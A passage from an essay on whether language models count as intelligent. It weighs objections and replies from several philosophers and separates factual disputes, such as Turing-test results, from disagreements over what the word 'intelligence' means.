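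The higher levels are a better answer to the training argument than conversation is. A model can copy a conversation about the weather because people have written down many of them, but an open problem has no written solution to copy. Simple imitation is therefore not a plausible explanation of AI's recent mathematical proofs.

Daily Nous quotes several of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections. Critics say models learn inefficiently, because a child needs far less language than a model does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in a year. To the objection that models do not set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions.

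Some readers of the site were not convinced. Will Conner objected that the Oracle illustrates their view but does nothing to refute the idea that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals. Daniel Story found their position inconsistent. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, yet they call it biased towards humans when critics bring up tasks that need a body. Story's point is fair, since anyone who uses people as the standard needs a reason for leaving out some of what people do.

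Another objection is that we understand language models better than we understand people. We formed the concept of intelligence by observing people, while engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting text. But, as Millière and Buckner argued, the aim of a model's training does not fully describe what the trained model does. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful". The objection would be stronger if researchers could explain a model's answers in detail and found nothing that looked like thinking.

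Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) reject the comparison altogether in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. They argue that human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective", so comparing a machine with a single person leaves out something essential. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) answers the question in the *Nature* title with yes in one sense and no in another.

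### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Experiments could settle some of these disputes, though the answers might change from one model to the next. Researchers could test whether practised judges recognise a language model after two hours. Marcus's challenge would show how well a machine follows a complicated story.

Other disputes would remain after all these experiments. Maudlin and Rapaport could agree on every result, and even on a complete description of how a model works, and still disagree about whether it was intelligent. Maudlin requires it to produce its replies in a way sufficiently like ours, while Rapaport would judge it by the replies. Conner could agree with Chen and colleagues that a model never sets its own goals but disagree about whether intelligence requires this. Both disputes are about what the word "intelligence" should mean. Each side can give reasons for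 its definition, such as its fit with the way we talk about animals, but we cannot find out which definition is correct by measuring the model.

The 25% in the Bayes example involves both kinds of disagreement. How often unintelligent machines pass is a question of fact, but nobody can count their passes without first deciding which machines are unintelligent. Almost everyone agrees that ELIZA is unintelligent, but people disagree about GPT-4.5. Someone who defines intelligence by what a system can do may count GPT-4.5's wins as passes by an intelligent machine, while someone who requires goals, a body or a life among people will count them as passes by an unintelligent one and conclude that imitation has become easy.
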